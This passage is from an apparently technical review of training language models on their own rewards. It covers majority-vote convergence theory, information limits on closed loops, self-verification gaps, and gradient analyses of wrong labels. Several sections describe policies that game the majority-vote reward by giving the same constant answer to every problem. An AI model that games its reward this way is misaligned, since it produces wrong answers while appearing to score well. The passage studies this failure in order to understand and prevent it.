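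The update also leaves the losing answers in their original proportions. In every row, the runner-up is 1.4 times as likely as all the other losing answers combined. Solutions that end in the majority answer also keep their relative proportions, so faulty working that reaches that answer gains as much, in proportion, as sound working.

The compounding from round to round depends on He et al.'s choice to measure the KL divergence from the current policy, which moves the reference point every round. If the reference point stayed at the original model and the majority answer didn't change, the optimum would be the same in every round and the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64.

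### How far the convergence theorem holds

He et al. turn this calculation into a theorem about training on a prompt. If the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining probability shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. The final policy gives only that answer, and the solutions that reach it keep their original relative probabilities.

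The proof in their appendix supports a weaker claim about speed. Real training takes one gradient step per round, which covers only part of the distance to that round's optimum. Call that part η. Once the probability left for other answers is small, each round multiplies it by about

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

The fraction of the remainder left after each round equals e^(−1/β) only when every update reaches its optimum (η = 1). With β = 1, full updates leave 37%. Updates that go a tenth of the way leave 94%, so reducing the remainder tenfold takes about 35 rounds instead of two or three.

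Even full updates reach the stated rate only gradually. In the table, the probability outside the majority answer falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and then 0.07, with successive ratios of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. One inequality in the proof wrongly uses the final ratio as an upper bound from the start, but the argument still holds because the ratio always stays below its initial value.

The main text's assumption that every update raises the majority answer's probability is also too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off at 0.7. The appendix fixes this by requiring η to stay above some fixed positive number.

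To test the theorem, He et al. trained a model on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers in each vote. The majority answer's share of the samples started between 7% and 15% and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. The same answer led throughout each run. This fits the predicted convergence, but the rise was uneven. In all four runs the largest jump came between steps 15 and 20, in one case from 26% to 80%, whereas a constant multiplier on the odds would have produced a smoother rise.

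The test also makes it unusually easy for the majority to stay the same. He and colleagues normally use eight answers per vote. In the worked example, if the other wrong answers rarely repeat, the correct answer outvotes the wrong favourite in about 36% of groups of eight and ties with it in 16%. Chance can therefore decide a close contest early in training. In the test, they also trained on one problem at a time, so updates for other problems could not disturb the majority.

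In He and colleagues' full training runs on DAPO, larger votes made training less stable, whereas they should have helped if chance were the main problem. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per prompt and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass of about 270 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to a stronger majority signal, but their formula does not predict the difference, because the factor e^(1/β) does not depend on the number of votes.

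He and colleagues also sketch an extension to confidence-based rewards, based on the claim that the more probable of two answers always earns the higher reward. That is true of sequence likelihood, but not of mean log-likelihood when the answers differ in length. Ten tokens with probability 0.8 each have a total probability of 0.107 and a mean log-likelihood of −0.22. A hundred tokens with probability 0.95 each have a lower total probability, 0.006, but a higher mean log-likelihood, −0.05. Training on mean log-likelihood can therefore promote text that the original model seldom wrote, including long repetitions. They concede that self-certainty does not fit the claim either and needs its own analysis.

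### Why accuracy can fall below where it began

Sharpening each problem separately would bring a model to its original majority-vote accuracy. He and colleagues report vote accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Votes between two answers were right 33.2% of the time, which should be close to the accuracy of a single answer, because two answers either agree or tie. Votes among 1,024 answers were right 50.8% of the time. Sharpening alone should therefore have raised the model's accuracy from about 33% to about 51%.

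After 100 passes of majority-vote training on those 30 problems, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, went from about 28% to 48.9%, although a majority vote over 1,024 of its answers had originally been right only 37.3% of the time. To pass its original majority-vote accuracy, a model must change its most common answer from wrong to right on some problems. The theorem's assumption of a fixed majority must have failed on those problems.

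The same assumption failed in the DAPO collapse reported by Shafayat and colleagues, when the constant answer 1 replaced the original majority answer on most problems.

Any policy that gives each problem one fixed answer earns the maximum reward from a majority vote, including a policy that gives every problem the same answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways to assign one answer to each of 30 problems. All of them earn the same reward, but only one is the answer key. The outcome of training therefore depends on the starting model and on what is easiest for the network to learn, and a constant answer is easy because it does not depend on the question.

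*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trick with a policy that answers 0 to every mathematics problem. Its method, CoVo, tries to prevent this by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. CoVo divides each solution into steps and, after every step, computes the probability the model assigns to each final answer in the group. A solution scores well if its own answer leads after most steps and no rival leads late in the solution. By these definitions, when the whole group agrees, the shared answer has no rivals and leads after every step, so a policy that always answers 0 gets the top consistency score. Zhang, Yao and colleagues exclude unanimous groups from their analysis on the grounds that such groups contain little to learn from. But a collapsed policy produces only unanimous groups, so the consistency score could not reverse the collapse.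 CoVo also rewards less predictable reasoning, which discourages uniformity, but this bonus does not measure correctness either.

Giving the same answer to every problem raises the reward most when new problems keep arriving. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the policy came to repeat the same answer across its attempts at nearly every problem, yet its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the votes on so few problems soon became unanimous, which ended the useful updates before the policy found a shortcut. This is roughly what the theorem predicts. In a large training set, each batch brings new problems on which the votes disagree, so training keeps rewarding a general habit of agreeing.

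Larger models may learn the shortcut sooner. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and that an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one. Two pairs are too few for a general rule, but they give some reason to doubt that more capable models can train longer before collapsing, as the Model Collapse Step results had suggested.

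### A fixed reward model compared with a moving one

Before anyone trained models on their own confidence, researchers had already seen true quality rise and then fall while the reward kept rising. Developers often train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the policy to score well on it. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when the policy optimises this proxy too hard, comparing its score with a gold score that stood for true quality.

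In that setting the reward model's weights do not change, so a text keeps the same score throughout training. Under a majority vote, however, answering "1" to the same problem can earn a reward of 0 at the start of training and a reward of 1 after the collapse.

This makes a self-assigned reward harder to inspect and repair. A developer needs to test a fixed reward model against a set of known wrong answers only once, but would have to keep repeating the test for a majority vote. If a policy exploits a fixed reward model, the developer can have people rate the overrated text and retrain the reward model on their ratings, which isn't possible with a majority vote because it has no weights of its own.

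*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. Long tails make the strong form more likely. But a majority-vote reward and a gold reward are both either 0 or 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and very large errors cannot explain the DAPO collapse. More likely, training changed how often the vote was wrong.

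Shafayat and colleagues' stable training with stored votes supports this explanation, but an experiment by He and colleagues complicates it. They had a model write eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards by a single vote on each problem, and then made 1,024 updates from those answers. The majority-vote reward reached 1, and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. He and colleagues read this as confirming that training can reach the optimum in their formula. But the formula describes a policy that keeps the model's original most common answers, and that policy would not score zero on tests where the model could already solve some problems.

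The two experiments differ in what stayed fixed. Shafayat and colleagues stored only the labels, and the policy generated new answers at every step. He and colleagues also stored the answers, so by the end the policy was learning from answers generated by a much earlier version of itself. Keeping the reward fixed removes one source of instability, but outdated samples alone may be enough to ruin a policy.

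A KL penalty is the usual protection against over-optimising a reward model. It keeps the policy close to the original model, where the reward model's scores are more reliable, but even there the protection has limits. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose subtitle states that such a penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward. A simple calculation suggests why. Moving a small probability ε onto text that originally had probability q adds about ε · log(ε/q) to the divergence and ε times the text's reward to the average reward, so a large enough error in the reward outweighs the penalty.

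With a majority vote, the reward cannot exceed 1. The problem is that the original model already gives the wrong answer the highest probability. In the worked example, moving all probability to that answer adds ln(1/0.40) ≈ 0.92 to the divergence from the starting policy, compared with ln(1/0.35) ≈ 1.05 for the correct answer. The divergence penalty is therefore slightly smaller for the wrong answer.

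A penalty should work better against a constant answer, which is rare at first. If the original model answers 1 to some problem once in a million attempts, answering 1 every time adds about 13.8 to the divergence. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001, so the penalty would reduce the reward by only 0.014, or less if the software averages it over the tokens of a long answer. Going from 60% agreement to a unanimous vote increases the reward by 0.40. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be almost 30 times as strong to remove the incentive.

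He and colleagues tried a penalty coefficient of 0.005 with the majority-vote reward, which delayed the collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. Self-certainty was the only one of the five rewards they tested that did not eventually collapse with a penalty. They argue that a method designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilise a reward that changes with the policy. The penalty may instead have been too weak, and only runs with much larger coefficients could separate the two explanations. But a larger coefficient would hold back correct answers as much as wrong ones.

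Early stopping avoids choosing a coefficient, but it requires outside labels, because the reward cannot be used to tell when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues used roughly 170 labelled problems, which were enough to reveal a steep fall in accuracy. A slow fall would be harder to detect with that many problems, because a score near 50%, with one answer per problem, has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

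Stopping at the peak also leaves in place the harm training has already done. The peak is the checkpoint with the best average accuracy, but accuracy on problems where the favourite answer was wrong may have been falling since the first update, as it does in the worked example. That checkpoint can therefore be more confident in some wrong answers than the original model was.

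## What theory says a closed loop can and cannot gain

The collapses described so far came from particular rewards, and a better reward might avoid them. But it is mathematically impossible for any closed loop to give the model new information, because all the loop's data come from the model. The model can still gain a great deal of ability without new information.

### The information argument

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument as it applies to models that write their own training data over many rounds. It measures what a model knows by mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let X be what the model is meant to learn, treated as a random variable, and let Pₜ be the model's parameters at the start of round t.

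1. The model generates training data Qₜ from Pₜ and random noise. These data add nothing about X to what Pₜ already holds, so I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = I(Pₜ; X).
2. Training turns Pₜ and Qₜ into new parameters, Pₜ₊₁.
3. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, processing a quantity cannot increase its mutual information with something else. Training is a kind of processing, so I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X).
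4. Therefore I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X), and the same holds in every later round.

The argument assumes that data generation and training use no signal about X beyond Pₜ, and that their randomness is independent of X. The limit, which Wang and colleagues call Generative Containment, applies to any algorithm that meets this assumption. New data or a check against true answers would break the assumption.

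Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight, and a model has only the report of a witness who is right 80% of the time. The model can restate the report, debate it with copies of itself and train on the transcripts, but its guess will be right at most 80% of the time.

The inequality sets a maximum and allows a loop to stay at the same level forever, so it does not predict the collapses in the training runs.

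### Knowledge that a model does not express

A model can become much more accurate without gaining any information. Suppose that, for each of many questions, a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest over thousands of rare answers, and that each answer is right as often as its probability suggests. A random sample is then right about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the model instead always gives its most likely answer, it is right 10% of the time.

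Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) develop a theory of this kind of gain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The data processing inequality implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own outputs, but they suggest that it may contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. Self-improvement would then use computation to make this existing knowledge usable.

In their framework, a self-reward is any score that depends only on the original model and the answer being scored. Sharpening means training a new model to give the answers with the highest self-reward. Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole answer. The original model computes this score throughout training, so the score does not shift as a majority vote does.

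A model can easily score an answer this way by multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the highest-scoring answer is hard because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss that answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Two continuations follow A with probability 0.5 each, and one continuation follows B with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, but the most likely text starts with B and has probability 0.36. Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most likely text is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely text when that text's probability is above one half, so sharpening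 only needs to raise it past that point.

The number of samples sharpening needs depends on how often the original model already produces its most likely answer, y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts x of 1/π(y* | x), where π is the original model. If the most likely answer appears once in a thousand samples on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove a lower bound: for some families of models, any method that works by sampling and scoring needs samples roughly in proportion to this coefficient. They also prove that drawing many answers to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the most likely one comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can need far fewer samples, but the proof requires a clear margin between the best answer and the next best, and a family of models with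 a suitably simple structure.

The coverage condition is hard to meet for long answers. If every token of the most likely text has probability 0.9, a 1,000-token text appears about once in 10⁴⁶ samples. Huang and colleagues relax the condition by accepting answers that are nearly the most likely. A larger limitation is that none of the guarantees cover correctness. They establish when a model can learn to give its most likely answer, but whether that answer is right has to be tested empirically.

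To test this, Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 answers per question from seven models on six sets of questions and selected the answer with the highest log-probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and question set, but the results against greedy decoding were mixed. The method did badly when the model was weak on the task or when short answers that skipped the reasoning had the highest log-probability. Fine-tuning on the selected answers made Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, about 19% more accurate on MATH, relative to greedy decoding before training, but only about 2% more accurate on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers trained only on combinations that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint.

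### How much a model gains from judging its own answers

A model can also judge answers by reading them and writing a verdict. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this helps. Let J(f) be the average true score of answers from a model f. A judge g gives each answer y to a prompt x an estimated score û(x, y), and a function w converts the score into a weight, for example 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. Reweighting f's answers produces a new distribution f′:

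f′(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y))

The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose 40% of its answers to a question are right, and it accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. It keeps 62% of all answers, of which 0.32/0.62 ≈ 51.6% are right, so the gap is about 11.6 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible. In this example, the largest possible gain is 60 points, so the relative gap is about 0.19.

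Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models in several families, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. When the models reasoned in writing before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap increased steadily with the computation used in pretraining. They conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because strong models have less room to improve. The smallest models mostly had no gap, even on problems they could sometimes solve.

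When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's strength and shrank with the writer's, because stronger writers' mistakes were harder to detect. In self-improvement, the writer and the judge grow stronger together, so the two effects oppose each other.

A model may fail to judge its own answers usefully even when a task is easy to check in theory. Large sudoku puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, but when models filtered their own answers to 288 four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models gained anything. The 72-billion-weight version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-weight version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku. If so, a model's ability to judge comes from its training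 data, much as its ability to answer does.

The gap also shrinks with repeated training. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds at every size tested, from 7 to 72 billion weights. Some of the first round's improvement came from better formatting. The models also became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They may have been rejecting rare correct answers and settling on common wrong ones.

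### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of them correctly, but judging their own answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Asking a model to check its answer does not help if it has never seen the fact, because it cannot work the fact out.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) report results that seem to contradict this. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and tested them after each pass through the training sentences. The models learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the old answers, but they could still recognise many of them.

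The two results are compatible because they concern different tests. Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer and asked the model to confirm it, whereas filtering can only choose among answers the model has written. If the model recognises the correct name but never writes it, filtering has no correct answer to keep. The model could instead check a list of candidate names, but if it accepts 10% of false names, a list of 1,000 would leave about 100 wrong names along with the right one.

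Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and continued training on the new versions. The models switched to producing the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A loop that used such a model as its judge would approve outdated answers, and nothing inside the loop would show which version was current.

### What makes a loop closed

The information argument does not cover systems that use teacher models or outside verifiers, although people sometimes call any training without human supervision a closed loop. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as repeated, automated learning without continuous human involvement, and allows both teacher models and outside verifiers.

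In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) distinguish autonomy from "epistemic closure". They call a loop closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. An automated laboratory could run for years without people and still be open, because its experiments could prove its theories wrong.

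The argument begins with pure imitation. If a new model is trained to reproduce its predecessor's output distribution Q, its expected loss is the entropy of Q plus the KL divergence of the new model from Q. The entropy is fixed, and the divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so perfect training produces an exact copy. Any improvement must come from something that favours some outputs over others. In a closed loop, that preference comes from the model, so a rising score may only mean that the model has become more self-consistent.

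A chess or Go program can become very strong by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Zenil and colleagues argue that this loop is not closed, because the rules determine who has won, so self-play is not a counterexample. The program generates almost every position it learns from, but becoming more confident in a bad move does not change the result of a lost game. When the reward comes from a majority vote, however, a wrong answer is rewarded once the policy gives it often enough.

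Chess has a fixed definition of success, but Zenil and colleagues doubt that general self-improvement can rely on one. A system investigating an unfamiliar physical process may have to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish two theories, so its standards of evaluation must develop along with its theories. The more of those standards come from the system itself, the harder it is to tell whether it is discovering anything or only becoming more consistent.

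They conclude that open-ended self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", meaning building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them. In their title, they give this as a reason to think that self-improvement is not near. But they accept any neural network that performs these operations as meeting the requirement, and they say that leading developers' systems already include some of them. The requirement therefore rules out pure imitation, and perhaps majority voting on final answers, but not a language model that writes programs and runs them.

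### Theorem proving as a test of the argument

Suppose a model tries to prove theorems from fixed axioms, and X is the set of provable statements. The axioms determine X, so a reasoner with unlimited time has no uncertainty about it, and X has zero mutual information with anything else. The inequality is then 0 ≤ 0 throughout training, whether the model can prove nothing or every theorem in the system. If we instead treat X as uncertain because real reasoners have limited time, a proof found by computation alone reduces that uncertainty, and the assumption that processing supplies no signal about X fails.

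A closed loop can gain a lot of ability without gaining new information. For example, a short program could list all possible texts in order of length and keep those that a proof checker accepts. The axioms, the checker and the program together might fit in a small file, yet the program would eventually prove every provable statement. The search would take far too long in practice, because an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts that are 1,000 characters long. A trained model is valuable because it finds proofs without trying every text.

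Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish the information in a dataset from the part that a reasoner with limited resources can reach. In their example, a list contains a single 1 among zeros, and the task is to report its position. A list of 1,024 entries contains 10 bits of information about the position, but a reader who inspects only half of the entries gains 5.5 bits on average. More computation lets the reader gain more of those 10 bits but doesn't increase the total.

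A loop with an outside proof checker is not closed. If the model learned to carry out the checker's steps itself without error, the loop would be closed, because the verdicts would come from the model's own weights, but they would be just as reliable. Reliability therefore depends on whether the check stays correct as the model changes. Training does not change an outside checker, but if an update made the model accept one invalid step, the loop would also reward every later proof that used that step.

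In other subjects, reasoning can add much less. Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on past lottery numbers, which receive little lasting coverage, and the models never became reliable at both recalling and recognising them. Reasoning cannot recover a winning number that is missing from a model's training data, so here the information limit also limits ability. In medicine and engineering, which lie between the two cases, a model may be able to draw many conclusions from what it has read, but it cannot deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

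The assumption also rarely holds fully in real training, because people usually write the questions and use labelled tests to choose checkpoints. Even the software that counts votes contains human knowledge about when two expressions are equal. The information argument therefore applies strictly to very few published experiments, though this outside information may be too limited to correct a model's mistakes about particular answers.

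### Training on a predecessor's text

Zenil and colleagues use a calculation to isolate one cause of model collapse, in the data sense. Each generation consists of N examples drawn at random from the previous one, and diversity is the probability that two random examples differ. Each new generation multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N. With 100 examples per generation, 37% of the original diversity remains on average after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500. Rare items disappear first. At this size, an item that makes up 1% of the examples has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single generation, after which it cannot return.

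Keeping the old data preserves most of the diversity. If each new batch of 100 joins a growing pool that includes the original examples, and the next batch is drawn from the whole pool, generation t + 1 multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/(N(t + 1)²). The losses shrink fast enough that about 99.4% of the diversity survives however long the process continues. Random sampling is the only feature of neural networks that the calculation includes, but its direction agrees with the experimental literature. Zenil and colleagues report that models tend to degrade when synthetic data replace the earlier data, and that accumulating or retaining data can prevent this. Wang and colleagues cite Bertrand and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues for the same conclusion.

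Fresh real data can help even if its share shrinks with each generation. In a second calculation, which ignores sampling noise, Zenil and colleagues mix some of the true distribution into each generation. If the real share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model's initial error shrinks towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error never disappears. The results differ because the first sequence of shares adds up to infinity, while the second has a finite sum.

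Another remedy is to check synthetic examples before training on them. Song and colleagues cite Gillman and colleagues (2024) as evidence that a reliable verifier can help prevent collapse. Because a verifier only removes bad examples, it cannot bring back good ones that the model no longer produces.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference. They ran a basic self-training loop on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, scoring its answers against the ground truth. Accuracy on MATH rose to 43.0% in round 4 and then fell to 28.9%. Over the same period, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solutions among the eight fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, which suppresses less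 common correct solutions.

This loop used an outside signal, so it did not meet their theorem's assumption, and a lack of outside information cannot fully explain its decline. A loop with correct labels can still lose ability if its outputs become less varied.

### How high the ceiling is

The inequality does not quantify how much a particular model could gain from a closed loop. It holds both for a model whose outputs already reflect nearly all the knowledge stored in its weights and for one whose outputs reflect little of it.

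Wang and colleagues try to detect when a loop is running out of new material. After each round, they fit a small separate language model to that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. With a perfect fit, this "learnable information gain" would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. In six self-training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% at the best checkpoints. This rule uses no labelled test, which weakens the case that developers always need labels to know when to stop.

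However, the measure detects new text, whether or not it is correct. Random characters would register a large gain because they are very hard to predict from the previous round. So the majority-vote policy that ended in near-random text might have seemed to be learning as it collapsed. A gain near zero is also ambiguous, because the loop may have used up the model's knowledge or may simply be repeating itself.

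The number of bits is also a poor guide to accuracy. Choosing the best of Wang and colleagues' 15 checkpoints requires at most log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits of outside information, but the choice can determine whether accuracy on MATH is 28.9% or 43.0%. A developer who lets a few bits into a loop can therefore change the outcome considerably.

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to draw many answers to each question and check whether any is right, though a right answer is useful only if something can identify it. Huang and colleagues found that 50 samples almost always included a right answer. This is weak evidence that the models had a great deal of hidden knowledge, because four of the six sets consisted of true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, where 50 random guesses would nearly always include the right option.

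Song and colleagues' results suggest that a model using only one method to judge its own answers does not gain all it could from self-judgement. They asked Qwen-2-72B to judge its answers in three different ways. The best single method raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three tests raised it by 3.7. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the additional gain came from knowledge that no single method had fully extracted. A loop that stops improving has therefore reached the limit of its method of questioning the model, and a better method might extract more from the same weights.

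## Evidence that wrong self-labels can still help, and how far repairs go

Training on majority votes does not always end in collapse. Some runs stay stable for hundreds of steps, and a model can get better at unseen problems even when nearly all the labels it trains on are wrong. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately cannot produce that result, so the benefit must pass between problems through the shared weights.

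### Small training sets and wrong majorities

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, using random subsets of DAPO that ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model went through the smallest subset 600 times and the largest barely more than once. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

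He and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the policy moves from the starting model. After 600 steps, the KL divergence between the two was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. (These figures must be averages per token, since turning a 60% majority into a unanimous one requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.60) ≈ 0.51 over a whole answer.) They suggest that a model trained on a few problems overfits to them without changing its general behaviour. Its updates may also stop once the votes are unanimous, as Shafayat and colleagues suggested for their run on 30 AIME problems. Under either explanation, the run is safe because the model learns only a little from it.

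Test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled test questions, usually involves few enough problems to benefit from this. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, accuracy rose on both those problems and AIME 2024 without collapsing. In a run on the full DAPO dataset with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell.

They also built a training set on which the votes would be wrong. They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem and picked 32 problems where a wrong answer got more than 40% of the votes. Training used fresh votes among eight answers. One or two of the 32 votes were right at a few early steps, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and the AMC still improved, even though the policy had become certain of wrong answers to its training problems.

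This gain could come from better formatting, since there was no comparison run trained on random rewards. Measurements of the updates themselves test more directly whether wrong votes push a model in a useful direction.

### Comparing vote updates with gold updates

For each answer, the training software computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights makes that answer more probable. It multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage and sums the results over the batch. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this sum determines what the model learns, so analyzing one prompt at a time can mislead.

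They stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer, so they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced on the same answers. They could then compare two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Most of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt, so even two gold updates from different sets of prompts had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the prompts into halves and computed three cosines: X between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y between the two gold updates, and Z between the two vote updates. The choice of prompts adds noise that lowers all three, but it cancels in the ratio

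c = X / √(YZ)

This ratio estimates the cosine between the vote and gold updates in an unlimited batch. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so c ≈ 0.997. Across five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. An estimate can exceed 1 even though a true cosine cannot. The Llama estimates are the least certain, with intervals of roughly 0.92 to 1.07.

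The comparison leaves out prompts on which every answer earns the same gold reward, since these produce no gold update. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 prompts, including some that the model never solved. On those, a vote could still train the model towards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues put the prompts back, c was 0.985, still within error of 1, but the part of the vote update that pointed away from the gold direction grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the gold update. Harder training sets contain more problems that a model never solves, which may help explain why votes fail sooner on DAPO than on MATH.

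A wrong label does little damage because it barely affects the model's answers to its own prompt. Wilson and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base slightly along one prompt's gradient, and then by the same amount along a different prompt's. Moving along the first prompt's own gradient changed its output less than twice as much as moving along the other prompt's. In batches of 64 or 128, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In batches of eight, the share was between 3% and 30%, depending on the model. In He and colleagues' runs on single problems, it was necessarily 100%, which is why those runs showed almost pure sharpening.

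In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had both right and wrong answers, with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a very small update using the majority-vote labels would still make correct answers more probable on 82% of these prompts, though this is a prediction rather than an observed change. For each such prompt, the other prompts in the batch contributed 0.075 to the cosine between the update and the gradient from the prompt's own gold label, almost the same as under gold labels (0.074). The prompt's wrong label contributed only 0.007.

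### When wrong labels cancel

If a model makes unrelated mistakes on a hundred problems, the updates that reward them point in different directions and largely cancel. But if it drops a minus sign whenever it moves a term across an equation, the updates that reward its wrong answers strengthen the same habit, even if the answers all differ. Wilson and colleagues express this as a criterion based on error coherence, the degree to which wrong labels on different prompts push the parameters in the same direction.

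They divide the vote update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

vote update = (1 − β) · gold update + E

Here β is the share of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. Let R be the length of E divided by the length of the gold update. By Pythagoras,

cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

R depends on how the lengths of sums grow. Take B vectors with typical length s and average alignment ρ, meaning the average cosine between pairs, weighted by length. Squaring their sum gives B terms of size s², one for each vector with itself, and B(B − 1) terms that average ρs², one for each ordered pair:

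length² = Bs² + B(B − 1)ρs² = Bs²(1 + (B − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, the length grows as √B, like the distance covered by a random walk, but for any positive ρ it eventually grows in proportion to B.

The gold update is a sum of B such vectors, one per prompt. If a fraction ε of the prompts have wrong majorities, E is a sum of εB vectors. Let κ be the average alignment of these errors and q their typical length relative to the gold gradients. Dividing one squared length by the other gives

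R² = εq² · (1 + (εB − 1)κ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

For a batch of 256 prompts with 40% wrong labels, a gold alignment of 0.022, q = 1 and β = 0, the denominator of R² is 1 + 255 × 0.022 = 6.61. If the errors are unrelated (κ = 0), R² = 0.40/6.61 ≈ 0.061 and the cosine is 0.97. If their alignment is 0.045, the numerator becomes 0.40 × 5.56, so R² ≈ 0.34 and the cosine is 0.865. An unlimited batch would raise the cosine to 1 with unrelated errors but only to 0.868 with aligned ones, so more data does little to reduce the effect of aligned errors.

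Wilson and colleagues measured the gold alignment of 0.022 for Qwen3-4B-Base on prompts with a correct majority. The vote errors had an alignment below 0.001, about the same as random rewards. The value of 0.045 is typical of their test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in which they corrupted gold rewards with a shared rule that reversed the scores of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

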